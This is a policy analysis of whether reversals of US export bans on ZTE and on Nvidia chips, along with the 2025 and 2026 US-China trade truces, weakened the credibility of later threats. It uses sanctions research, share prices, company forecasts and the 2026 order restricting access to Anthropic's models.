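Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Sixty would give in if sanctioned and 40 never would, but the government can't tell them apart. Most of the 60 give in at once, because holding out would only add to their losses. A few bluff, hoping the government will mistake them for one of the 40 and drop the threat.

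If the government gains 3 from a successful sanction and loses 1 from a failed one, about 13 of the 60 will bluff. Sanctioning everyone who refused would then gain about 39 and lose 40, so the government would be about equally well off imposing sanctions or backing down. If more targets bluffed, the government would always impose sanctions, and bluffing would no longer benefit them. If fewer did, it would always back down, which would lead more targets to bluff.

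47 targets gave in to the threat alone, and only about a quarter of the 53 that refused would give in to sanctions. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would conclude that they fail three times in four, and would miss the targets that gave in earlier. Peterson and Kleinberg avoid this mistake by starting from threats.

A second problem, that governments choose whom to threaten, is harder for studies of threats to avoid. Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, found that between 1950 and 2005 the United States was less likely to use sanctions when the target could more easily redirect its trade to other countries. If Washington also avoids threatening targets that no longer believe it, some of the damage from a backdown consists of threats it never makes, and studies of actual threats would understate the damage.

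They could also overstate it. If sanctions become more expensive for American exporters, Washington might drop a threat for that reason, and the next target might resist because it can see the same expense. Peterson's pattern would then appear even if the target had learned nothing from the earlier case. Kleinberg controls for trade, which removes some of this problem, but she measures all trade between two countries, not just trade in the goods at stake.

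Successful deterrence is even harder to see in export enforcement. ZTE became a public case because it broke the rules and BIS found out. A company that turned down an order from Iran after reading about the ZTE ban would not appear in any statistics.

### From states to firms

Peterson and Kleinberg studied how governments respond to threats, but a firm is less able to defy them. A government under sanctions can ask its citizens to put up with hardship for years, whereas ZTE stopped its main operations within 24 days. A firm's lawyers also read BIS's settlements closely, so they would have noticed the $1 billion payment and the compliance coordinator as well as the early end of the ban.

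Some evidence suggests that enforcement officials expect firms to watch one another. In *Enforcing Economic Sanctions by Tarnishing Corporate Reputations*, Preble and Early (2023) studied the Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. They point out that companies answering compliance surveys consistently care more about their reputations than about fines. According to WITA, a trade association in Washington, they also found that the office gives larger penalties to well-known firms, and they argue that the publicity is meant to make smaller firms comply. If that works, the headlines about ZTE's ban in April and May 2018 may have frightened other companies, and BIS couldn't take those headlines back when it lifted the ban in July. But large penalties for famous firms don't show that smaller firms became more careful.

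Kleinberg found that the odds of a concession roughly doubled when a threat was precise about both the demand and the punishment. ZTE's suspended ban was precise about both, but the H20 letter contained no demand.

The military evidence applies better to Beijing, because Washington was yielding to a challenge when it lifted controls to restore the supply of rare earths. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured this kind of yielding and found that the country whose challenge succeeded drew a stronger lesson from it than onlookers did.

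### Lifting a ban and dropping a threat

Peterson's strongest result concerns threats that Washington didn't carry out, but BIS did carry out its threat against ZTE. Kleinberg's score counts a sanction as enforcement whatever happens after the government imposes it. If she had scored firms the same way, the ZTE ban would have improved America's record, even though BIS lifted it after only 89 days.

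Peterson's findings therefore don't prove that reversals weaken later threats. His weaker result, on sanctions that Washington imposed, would suggest that ZTE's ban made the next Chinese company slightly more likely to comply. That isn't safe to assume either, because the result doesn't account for how long the sanctions lasted or what the target gave up to end them.

A closer match for Peterson's backdowns came in March 2022, when BIS left ZTE's ban suspended after a judge found that the company had violated its criminal probation. That decision attracted far less attention than the 2018 rescue, so fewer onlookers could have learned from it.

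### One president or the whole country

Trump was president when BIS lifted the ban on ZTE in 2018 and when it agreed to license H20 exports in 2025. A Chinese executive might reasonably take the reversals as evidence about Trump and expect his successor to behave differently.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no sign that a change of leader clears a country's reputation for yielding. After a country had yielded, its chance of facing a new challenge was statistically much the same whether or not the leader who yielded was still in office. Research by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth suggests that both leaders and countries can have reputations.

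Export-control disputes may depend more on the individual leader than most disputes do. Trump presented ZTE's relief as a favour to Xi and said that he had negotiated the H20 payment with Jensen Huang, so observers have good reason to attribute the reversals to him. Even so, his past conduct did not reliably predict his later decisions, as Huawei's suppliers found after Osaka.

### The evidence that is missing

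To settle the question for firms, researchers would need to know how well companies complied before and after a public reversal such as ZTE's. They could compare foreign companies that relied heavily on American parts, and so had the most to fear from a similar ban, with companies in the same business that bought little from the United States. If firms learned from the reversal that bans are temporary, the dependent companies should have become more careful after the ban on 15 April 2018 and less careful after Trump's post on 13 May.

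Those dates are only 28 days apart, so annual compliance budgets would not separate the two effects. Records with specific dates would work better, such as job advertisements for compliance staff or decisions to turn down risky orders. Self-reported violations would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more lawbreaking or more honesty. Random checks on where American goods ended up would be more reliable, if BIS had made enough of them in both periods.

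Researchers could also ask compliance officers what they thought a ban would cost their company, how long it would last and what it would take to end it. Answers given before BIS lifted the ban would be most useful, since people who know the outcome may misremember what they expected.

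## What firms did after the reversals

Few researchers have asked companies how far they believe American threats, but companies reveal some of their expectations when they forecast sales, turn down orders or change their products. Investors reveal theirs in what they pay for a supplier's shares. The three views of reversals predict different behaviour:

| Measure | If reversals weaken threats | If negotiable controls give leverage | If changeable controls drive customers away |
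|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts to investors | Exporters keep banned sales in their forecasts, expecting relief | Exporters put the sales back once someone has met Washington's terms | Exporters leave the sales out even after relief |
| Share prices | Suppliers fall less at each new ban | Suppliers recover when the target accepts terms | Suppliers stay below their old price after relief |
| Violations | More of them after a cheap reversal | Fewer among firms whose relief depends on good conduct | Little change, as buyers move to goods outside US rules |
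| Products and releases | Firms go ahead and negotiate later | Firms clear their plans with officials first | Buyers choose other suppliers |

Most of the available evidence concerns American exporters. Their forecasts and share prices are a better guide to how long people expect a ban to last than to whether a Chinese company would risk one.

### ZTE's suppliers on the stock market

Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts company that makes optical components for telecoms networks, got about 30 percent of its revenue from ZTE. Oclaro got almost 20 percent and Lumentum 5 to 10 percent, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *3 Tech Stocks Surging on Trump's ZTE Tweet* (2018). Acacia's shares fell 36 percent on 16 April 2018, the first trading day after BIS signed the ban, as Fox Business' *Can Acacia Communications Survive the ZTE Disaster?* reported. They then recovered unevenly:

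| Date in 2018 | What had just happened | Acacia's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Nothing yet | About $40 |
| 16 April | BIS banned ZTE | About $26 |
| 11 May | ZTE had stopped its main operations | $31.50 |
| 14 May | Trump had promised to get ZTE back into business | $34.25 |
| 18 June | ZTE had signed its new settlement | $35.26 |
| 19 June | The Senate had voted to restore the ban | $33.90 at the opening |

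Investors do not seem to have expected a short ban. A three-month ban would cost Acacia about a quarter of a year's sales to ZTE, or 7 to 8 percent of its annual revenue, and a loss of that size makes the 36 percent fall in its share price hard to explain. The ban ended within three months, so investors had at first taken BIS more seriously than events justified.

Trump's post moved share prices less than the headlines at the time suggest. Acacia closed almost 9 percent higher on 14 May, while Xilinx gained 3.8 percent, Oclaro about 3 percent and Finisar 1 percent, according to AP's *Tech companies climb as Trump lobbies for China's ZTE*. Lumentum had agreed to buy Oclaro, so Oclaro's price was tied to the terms of that deal. But Acacia had regained about 40 percent of its loss before the post. Some investors may have bet on a settlement or decided that Acacia could find other customers.

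After the post, Acacia's share price moved with the political news. Benzinga reported that the shares fell 4.3 percent a few days later, when Trump wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE yet. They rose another 5.1 percent before the market opened on 7 June, when Wilbur Ross confirmed the settlement, although they had already been climbing for weeks because investors expected the ban to end (MarketWatch's *Acacia leads optical stocks higher after U.S. confirms deal with ZTE*).

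On 18 June, with the settlement signed, Acacia's shares were still about 12 percent below their price before the ban. That fits the view that customers and suppliers don't fully trust relief, but another possible explanation is that some of the lost sales were never coming back. Acacia had cut its forecast for second-quarter revenue in May, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications’ shares rise after Trump signals end to Chinese firm’s sanctions*.

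Acacia's share price after the Senate vote gives a rough measure of how safe investors thought the settlement was. It fell by nearly 5 percent early the next day, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications stock down after Senate upholds ZTE ban*. If a second ban would again have cut the price by 36 percent, the fall implies that investors thought the vote had raised the chance of one by about 14 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high, because Trump had threatened new tariffs on China the night before and shares were falling generally.

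ZTE's shareholders were much more frightened. Its Hong Kong shares dropped 27 percent after the vote, by which point the company had lost $7.2 billion of market value in a week, according to Fortune's *Why ZTE Shares Are Plunging Again* (2018). Some of that week's loss was a reaction to the original ban. The Hong Kong exchange had suspended trading in ZTE in April, so when trading resumed and the shares fell 42 percent in a day, as Fortune's *ZTE Shares Are Trading Again After Its Sanctions Deal With Trump* (2018) reported, investors were reacting to both the ban and the settlement. The 27 percent drop is a clearer measure of investors' fear that Congress might undo the deal, because ZTE had already agreed to everything BIS asked.

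One test of whether the ZTE reversal weakened later threats is whether suppliers' share prices fell less at the next ban. The best research on those prices pools many export controls and doesn't make that comparison, but it does show that investors take the controls seriously. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts, estimated in 2024 that controls on Chinese customers had reduced the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. Those suppliers' bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

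The same study found that once BIS restricts a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier becomes more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, including ones that no control covers. Suppliers that cut off lawful customers are taking the threat of controls seriously, because they either expect the controls to spread or think the legal risk isn't worth the sale. The customer loses its supply without having broken a rule. In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that a compliant firm is cut off, even without a BIS order against it.

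A later version, *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, adds that the suppliers struggled to find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. If so, they have a good reason to return to Chinese buyers when BIS lifts a ban, however reliable they think BIS is.

### What Nvidia and AMD told investors

A forecast is a better guide to a company's own expectations than its share price, since the company knows which licences it holds and which orders it has. Nvidia and AMD treated their restricted China chips as follows:

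| Date | Company | Position on licences | China AI-chip sales in the next quarter's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | H20 banned | None, with an expected loss of about $8 billion |
| August 2025 | AMD | BIS was reviewing its applications | None |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Some H20 customers had licences | None |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | H20 sales allowed | None |
| February 2026 | AMD | Some MI308 sales licensed | About $100 million |
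| February 2026 | Nvidia | H200 policy in force | None |
| November 2026 | Nvidia | H200 licensed, shipments stopped | None |

Nvidia's August 2025 forecast is the most telling example. The company forecast revenue of $54 billion, plus or minus 2 percent (about $1.1 billion), excluding the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips it thought it might ship. Even $2 billion in H20 sales would have exceeded that margin. Leaving the chips out turned out to be right, because Nvidia sold very few.

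This is roughly what the unreliable-supplier argument predicts, except that here it is the supplier who doubts that the business will last. Nvidia did not act as if it expected Washington to drop its bans. Nor did it restore the sales once it had a licence, though the leverage view would suggest otherwise.

Nvidia could have had other reasons to leave the sales out of its forecast, though. Shareholders may sue over a forecast that proves too high, but they rarely complain about one that proves too low. By late August 2025 there was also a risk that Chinese officials would block the chips. Outsiders can't tell how much of the zero forecast reflects that risk, how much reflects the chance that Washington will change its mind, and how much reflects the company's own caution.

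AMD was slightly bolder. In February 2026 it reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the previous quarter and included about $100 million in its next forecast, about 1 percent of the total forecast. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said she was forecasting nothing beyond that because the situation was changing so quickly. AMD seems to have counted only the sales it could already see, so its forecast may not reflect any opinion about American policy.

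Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia again left China out of its forecast in November 2026. But by then Nvidia had chosen to stop shipping its licensed chips, so it had no sales of them to forecast.

Beijing wasn't blocking chip-design software. In September 2025, two months after BIS withdrew its letters, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. Its shares fell by about 36 percent the next day. The company also blamed trouble at a large manufacturing customer and some of its own product decisions, so the letters can explain only part of the fall. Synopsys is still one of the few suppliers that publicly linked weak business after a reversal to the earlier ban.

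### Waiting for a licence

In March 2026, CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information-technology companies about licensing. Reviews averaged more than 180 days for 56 percent of respondents, and 33 percent reported waits of over 300 days. About 54 percent said delays had lost them business, and 62 percent said delays had damaged relationships with existing customers. In addition, 58 percent had lost customers to foreign competitors, and 42 percent had more than $10 million of exports held up.

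The last three figures probably describe only the companies that had lost business, because otherwise more companies would have lost customers to foreign competitors (58 percent) than had lost any business at all (54 percent). If so, about 31 percent of the whole sample lost customers to foreign competitors, and about 23 percent had more than $10 million held up.

In its commentary, CSIS doesn't say how many companies answered the survey or how it chose them. Companies unhappy with licensing are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the results aren't good evidence that half the industry lost sales this way.

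The figures are also weak evidence of whether anyone believes American threats. A Chinese customer may give up after 300 days because the chips haven't come, whether or not it thinks BIS is bluffing. The survey measures how the system treats exporters who follow the rules, and these exporters applied, waited and lost the customer anyway. That supports the worry about customers leaving, but as a result of slow licensing. Slow licensing is a separate problem from reversed bans, and BIS could fix either one without fixing the other.

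### Penalties and smuggling

If companies had concluded from the reversals that export rules don't matter, violations should have risen. The largest recent penalties don't show whether they did, because those penalties were for conduct too old to be a response to the reversals.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design software to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment it had sent to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. Washington was punishing American exporters heavily in the same months that it was loosening the rules for Nvidia, so exporters had little reason to think enforcement had weakened.

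Cadence's sales began three years before the ZTE ban, so the ban's reversal can't have caused them. The ban didn't stop them either. Any violations that the 2025 reversals encouraged may not lead to penalties until about 2030.

Estimates of chip smuggling are more current but very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. Both figures cover periods before Washington relented on the H20. They show that many people were willing to break strict rules, but without comparable figures for later periods, they can't show that smuggling rose afterward.

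Smuggling became more visible in 2026 through the House committee's licence records and the investigation linked to Jensen Huang's resignation. But the number of known cases depends on how hard investigators look. If they go from catching 5 of every 100 violations to catching 10, the number of known cases doubles even if the number of violations hasn't changed. The count also depends on when officials choose to act, and Commerce reportedly resisted acting for months in 2026.

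Even good figures on smuggling would be hard to interpret. Once a Chinese company can buy an H200 legally, it has less reason to buy a smuggled one, so smuggling of that chip could fall even if the reversal had made people less afraid of BIS. Blackwell chips would be a better test because the US government never allowed their sale to China. A jump in Blackwell smuggling just after the H200 decision would be some evidence that the decision had weakened respect for the remaining bans, if supply and prices hadn't also changed.

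### An export ban on AI models

In June 2026 BIS applied its methods to a new kind of company, the AI developer Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying AI model. Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

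The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and issued the order only when the company refused. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the technique had turned up only minor software flaws, and that rival models already on the market could find them too. Each side had an interest in its own version. If Sacks is right, the government carried out a threat that Anthropic had defied. If he is wrong, the order, like the H20 letter, came without a demand that the company could meet.

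### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an is-informed letter. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power in the 2018 export-control law to place interim controls on emerging technology.

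US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. That condition is difficult to apply to Fable because users see only its answers, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the company's servers. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

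Commerce could reply that users can extract a good deal from a model through its answers alone. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously work back from a finished program to its source code, but that possibility doesn't lead BIS to treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

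Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover answers that help someone build tools for a cyberattack. But that reading would more easily justify blocking particular answers than banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

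A legal-technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic complied within hours of receiving it, although it disagreed with the decision. A company facing criminal penalties has to take an order seriously long before a court rules on its legality, so a doubtful legal basis does little to weaken the threat to a domestic company.

### The terms of the restoration

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

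In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models after the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

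This is a better case for the leverage view than either Nvidia decision. Washington cited a security problem and got mostly security commitments in return, with no share of the revenue. It is less certain how much of what it got was new, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

The assurance was weak. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could keep every commitment and still face restrictions again. ZTE's settlement also left the company at risk of a ban, but it set out in writing what would trigger one.

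### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, while most of the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says it limited the release at the government's request.

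In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and thinks OpenAI took note. It probably did, but OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of its next model since before the order, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Some staggering of the release might therefore have happened anyway, though OpenAI had not expected anything as severe as the government approving each customer.

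The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then examined the models, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But ten days after that order, Commerce shut off Anthropic's models under a different law, and a developer planning a launch would remember the shutdown.

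OpenAI continued to wait for officials after Commerce had lifted the controls on Anthropic, which doesn't fit the idea that people stop taking a threat seriously once Washington has reversed one. This is weak evidence, because the wait lasted only nine days and OpenAI had agreed to the limited release before the reversal. The two companies also differ from a Chinese chip buyer in important ways. They are within reach of American courts, need the government's goodwill on many other matters, and can lose customers to each other if they go a few weeks without a new product.

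### What developers say they expect

Neither company wants to repeat the experience or seems confident of avoiding it. OpenAI wrote that it did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default". It called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff he had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model".

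Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to write it into law with a fair and transparent process. It warned that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After the restoration, it asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cites Politico, some in the industry had begun to wish for the Biden-era regulation that many of them had been glad to see end.

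The companies made these public statements while negotiating with the government, and the statements describe what the companies want more than what they privately expect. Their actions are easier to interpret. Anthropic offered more access before its future releases, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Both acted as though officials might step in again.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing advanced models in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's think tank is liberal and often criticizes Trump. In his August article, he argued that the administration's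 steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though he conceded that no single step had created one.

"Licensing" may be too strong a word for a system in which nobody has to apply, but an actual licence would be better for developers in one respect. A company that applies for an H200 licence can read BIS's three conditions and prepare for them. A company that hasn't seen the AI framework has to ask officials what would satisfy them, and it can't easily prove afterwards that it did what they asked.

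## What China and US allies did after the reversals

China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths in April 2025, before Washington had reversed any of that year's controls. It stopped rare-earth exports in May, won relief in June and announced much broader controls in October. Chinese officials may have escalated because they saw that pressure worked. Or they may have had strong leverage by 2025 and would have used it whatever Washington had done before.

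### From the April tariffs to the London deal

CSIS traces China's preparations to 2020, when it adopted an export control law modelled heavily on the American system. In 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and some other materials. China had no such law when BIS banned ZTE in 2018, and Beijing got that ban lifted by asking during trade talks.

Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April 2025, and China added the seven rare earths to its control list within days. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 9 April Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. Rhodium Group notes that on the same day BIS sent Nvidia the letter restricting the H20. The timing suggests the H20 was part of the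 trade fight from the start, though officials could have prepared the letter earlier for security reasons.

Negotiators agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but it soon broke down. BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules, and China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely, according to CSIS. Buyers in every country lost supplies. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane.

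Under the June deal, which followed talks in London, China restored rare-earth licences and Washington ended its new restrictions. According to CSIS, Washington also agreed to license the H20 and, at least implicitly, to hold off on further controls. Lutnick and Bessent gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of the deal. China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington would lift a series of restrictions but did not name the chip.

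Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so access to the chip was probably not its top priority. A promise of no new controls would have been more valuable, especially to companies that had just lost access to their design software.

### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

If Washington did make that promise, it lasted about three months. In late September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed firms. Rhodium Group had described a draft of the rule in July, so American officials could say that Beijing knew it was coming, while Chinese officials could say that it broke the June understanding. Neither government had published a text that would settle the matter.

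Two weeks later China announced its own controls on five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. Beijing also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as BIS does over foreign chips made with American technology. The controls included a version of the 50 percent ownership rule. The ministry probably drafted much of this before BIS acted, since two weeks is a short time to write such broad controls.

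Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and each government suspended for a year the measures it had announced only weeks before. The exchange was less even than it appeared, because China kept its April licensing of the seven rare earths, which had given it most of its leverage.

### November 2026

The year ended without a permanent deal. The two governments extended the truce only briefly when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). On 9 November, BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to the same date that day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

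China also extended its relief for some American organisations. In April 2025 it had barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 16 of them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that this ban will stay suspended for two more months, though exporters must still apply for licences. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports the same extension for 11 companies on a separate blacklist.

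A week later, BIS filed its rule on renting AI chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

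Five days after that, Beijing made another concession. The Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The restrictions had been due to resume on 27 November, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). By early December, China appeared not to have carried out its threat of countermeasures.

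| American step | China's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licensing of seven rare earths | Geneva truce; the licensing stayed |
| Guidance on Huawei's chips, May 2025 | A halt to rare-earth exports | More American controls, then the June deal |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Much wider controls | Both governments suspended their measures |
| Rule on rented chips, November 2026 | A threat, then an extended pause on mineral restrictions | The rule stayed in force |

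### What Beijing may have learned

China's behaviour in 2025 fits both explanations, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that in April 2025 Beijing thought pressure had an even chance of winning relief, and held that belief about as firmly as if it had seen pressure work once and fail once. The June deal would have raised its estimate to two in three, and the Busan truce to three in four.

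Suppose relief is worth 100 to Beijing. If Beijing loses 30 by retaliating, retaliation is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.3. Beijing would then have retaliated in both April and October, even without the reversal in between. But if it lost 60 from the October controls, because they also frightened customers in other countries, the chance of success would have to be above 0.6. Beijing's estimate would have been too low in April but high enough after June.

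The case that China learned from the reversals is strongest for October, when it acted more broadly and took more risk than in the spring. The case is weak for April, because no reversal that year had yet shown that pressure worked, and China had spent five years building the system it used.

Beijing responded quietly in November 2026 and extended a concession. This counts somewhat against the learning explanation, because two earlier successes should have made Beijing readier to retaliate. It may have cared less about this rule, since it wants companies to use Chinese chips anyway. Or it may be waiting, since its two pauses expire 17 days apart in January and it can end one while keeping the other to bargain with.

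Chinese officials have said little in public about whether they think American controls are negotiable, but they treat the controls as a subject of negotiation. The Commerce Ministry complained that the November rule departed from an "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", and called for a return to consultation. Beijing would have objected to the rule anyway, but its appeal to a bargain between the two presidents implies that Washington had agreed to limit measures it describes as matters of national security.

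Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, was more direct about what Beijing had learned. "They won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once," he said. "They'll do it step by step" (AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report). He was describing distrust of American promises, a problem of assurance credibility, and did not suggest that Beijing thinks American threats are empty.

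One former official's account is weak evidence, but China's conduct fits it. By November 2026 China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for the year, but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. Analysts told Reuters that holding back gives Beijing leverage if Washington turns tougher. Beijing would have less need for that leverage if it expected Washington to keep its side of the deal, although governments have also long used slow delivery to win further concessions for the same promise.

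Beijing has good reason to doubt that American restraint will last. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls as expanding steadily since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". If Chinese officials see the same trend, they may have learned from the reversals that they can delay or soften particular controls without changing the direction of American policy. They would then have reason both to bargain and to keep building substitutes. Rhodium Group expected them to keep building substitutes even after the H20 decision.

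### China's controls on Japan and on AI

China has also used export controls in disputes that did not involve an American reversal. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan after Japanese comments about Taiwan angered it. Over the first two months, according to CSIS, exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent. In June Beijing banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, citing Japan's "re-militarization" (China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026)). In September Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit Japanese exports of a chemical used in chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

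China's treatment of Japan supports the view that Beijing uses export controls because it can. It was tightening its controls on Japan in the same year that it kept extending relief to the United States, which has more ways to retaliate. That fits Daryl Press's emphasis on power and interests. But the Japanese case came after China's successes in 2025, and Chinese officials might have been more cautious without them.

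On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but would let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June, however, the US Commerce Department had treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as something it could control. China's draft also exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers.

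The proposal looks less like retaliation than the rare-earth controls did. China supplies much of the world's magnets, but foreign users of Chinese AI models have American alternatives, and anyone can already download many of the Chinese models. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing probably also wants to keep valuable know-how in China. A final list could still give it something new to offer in negotiations.

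### The allies and chipmaking machines

Others besides Divyansh Kaushik expected the H20 decision to make Dutch and Japanese help harder to get. In August 2025 Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security said the two governments had to ask how long the American position would last. Her think tank had run a trade-war game in which the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the American team stopped pressing for it (Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*). Kilcrease wondered how far the result would apply to the real world. CSIS wrote in 2026 that allies fear being "left holding the bag" if Washington changes course, but it did not name a government that had refused a request for this reason.

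The Dutch had cooperated, somewhat reluctantly, before the reversal. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on chips, has never shipped its most advanced type to China. The Dutch government restricted exports of some older machines in 2023 and then extended its licensing requirement to two more models, which brought its rules into line with American ones, according to the South China Morning Post.

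In June 2025, a month before the H20 decision, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other countries must not undermine American controls by filling the gap, and threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate (van Gerven 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). Washington was already pressing its allies for tighter controls before the reversal, so the reversal can't explain all the later disagreements.

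Washington may also have asked less of its allies in the months that followed. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that BIS had drafted a rule to force Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on servicing machines in China, but the pause in new China controls after Busan probably eased some of the pressure. If Washington wasn't asking allies to act, their inaction isn't evidence that they had lost trust in it.

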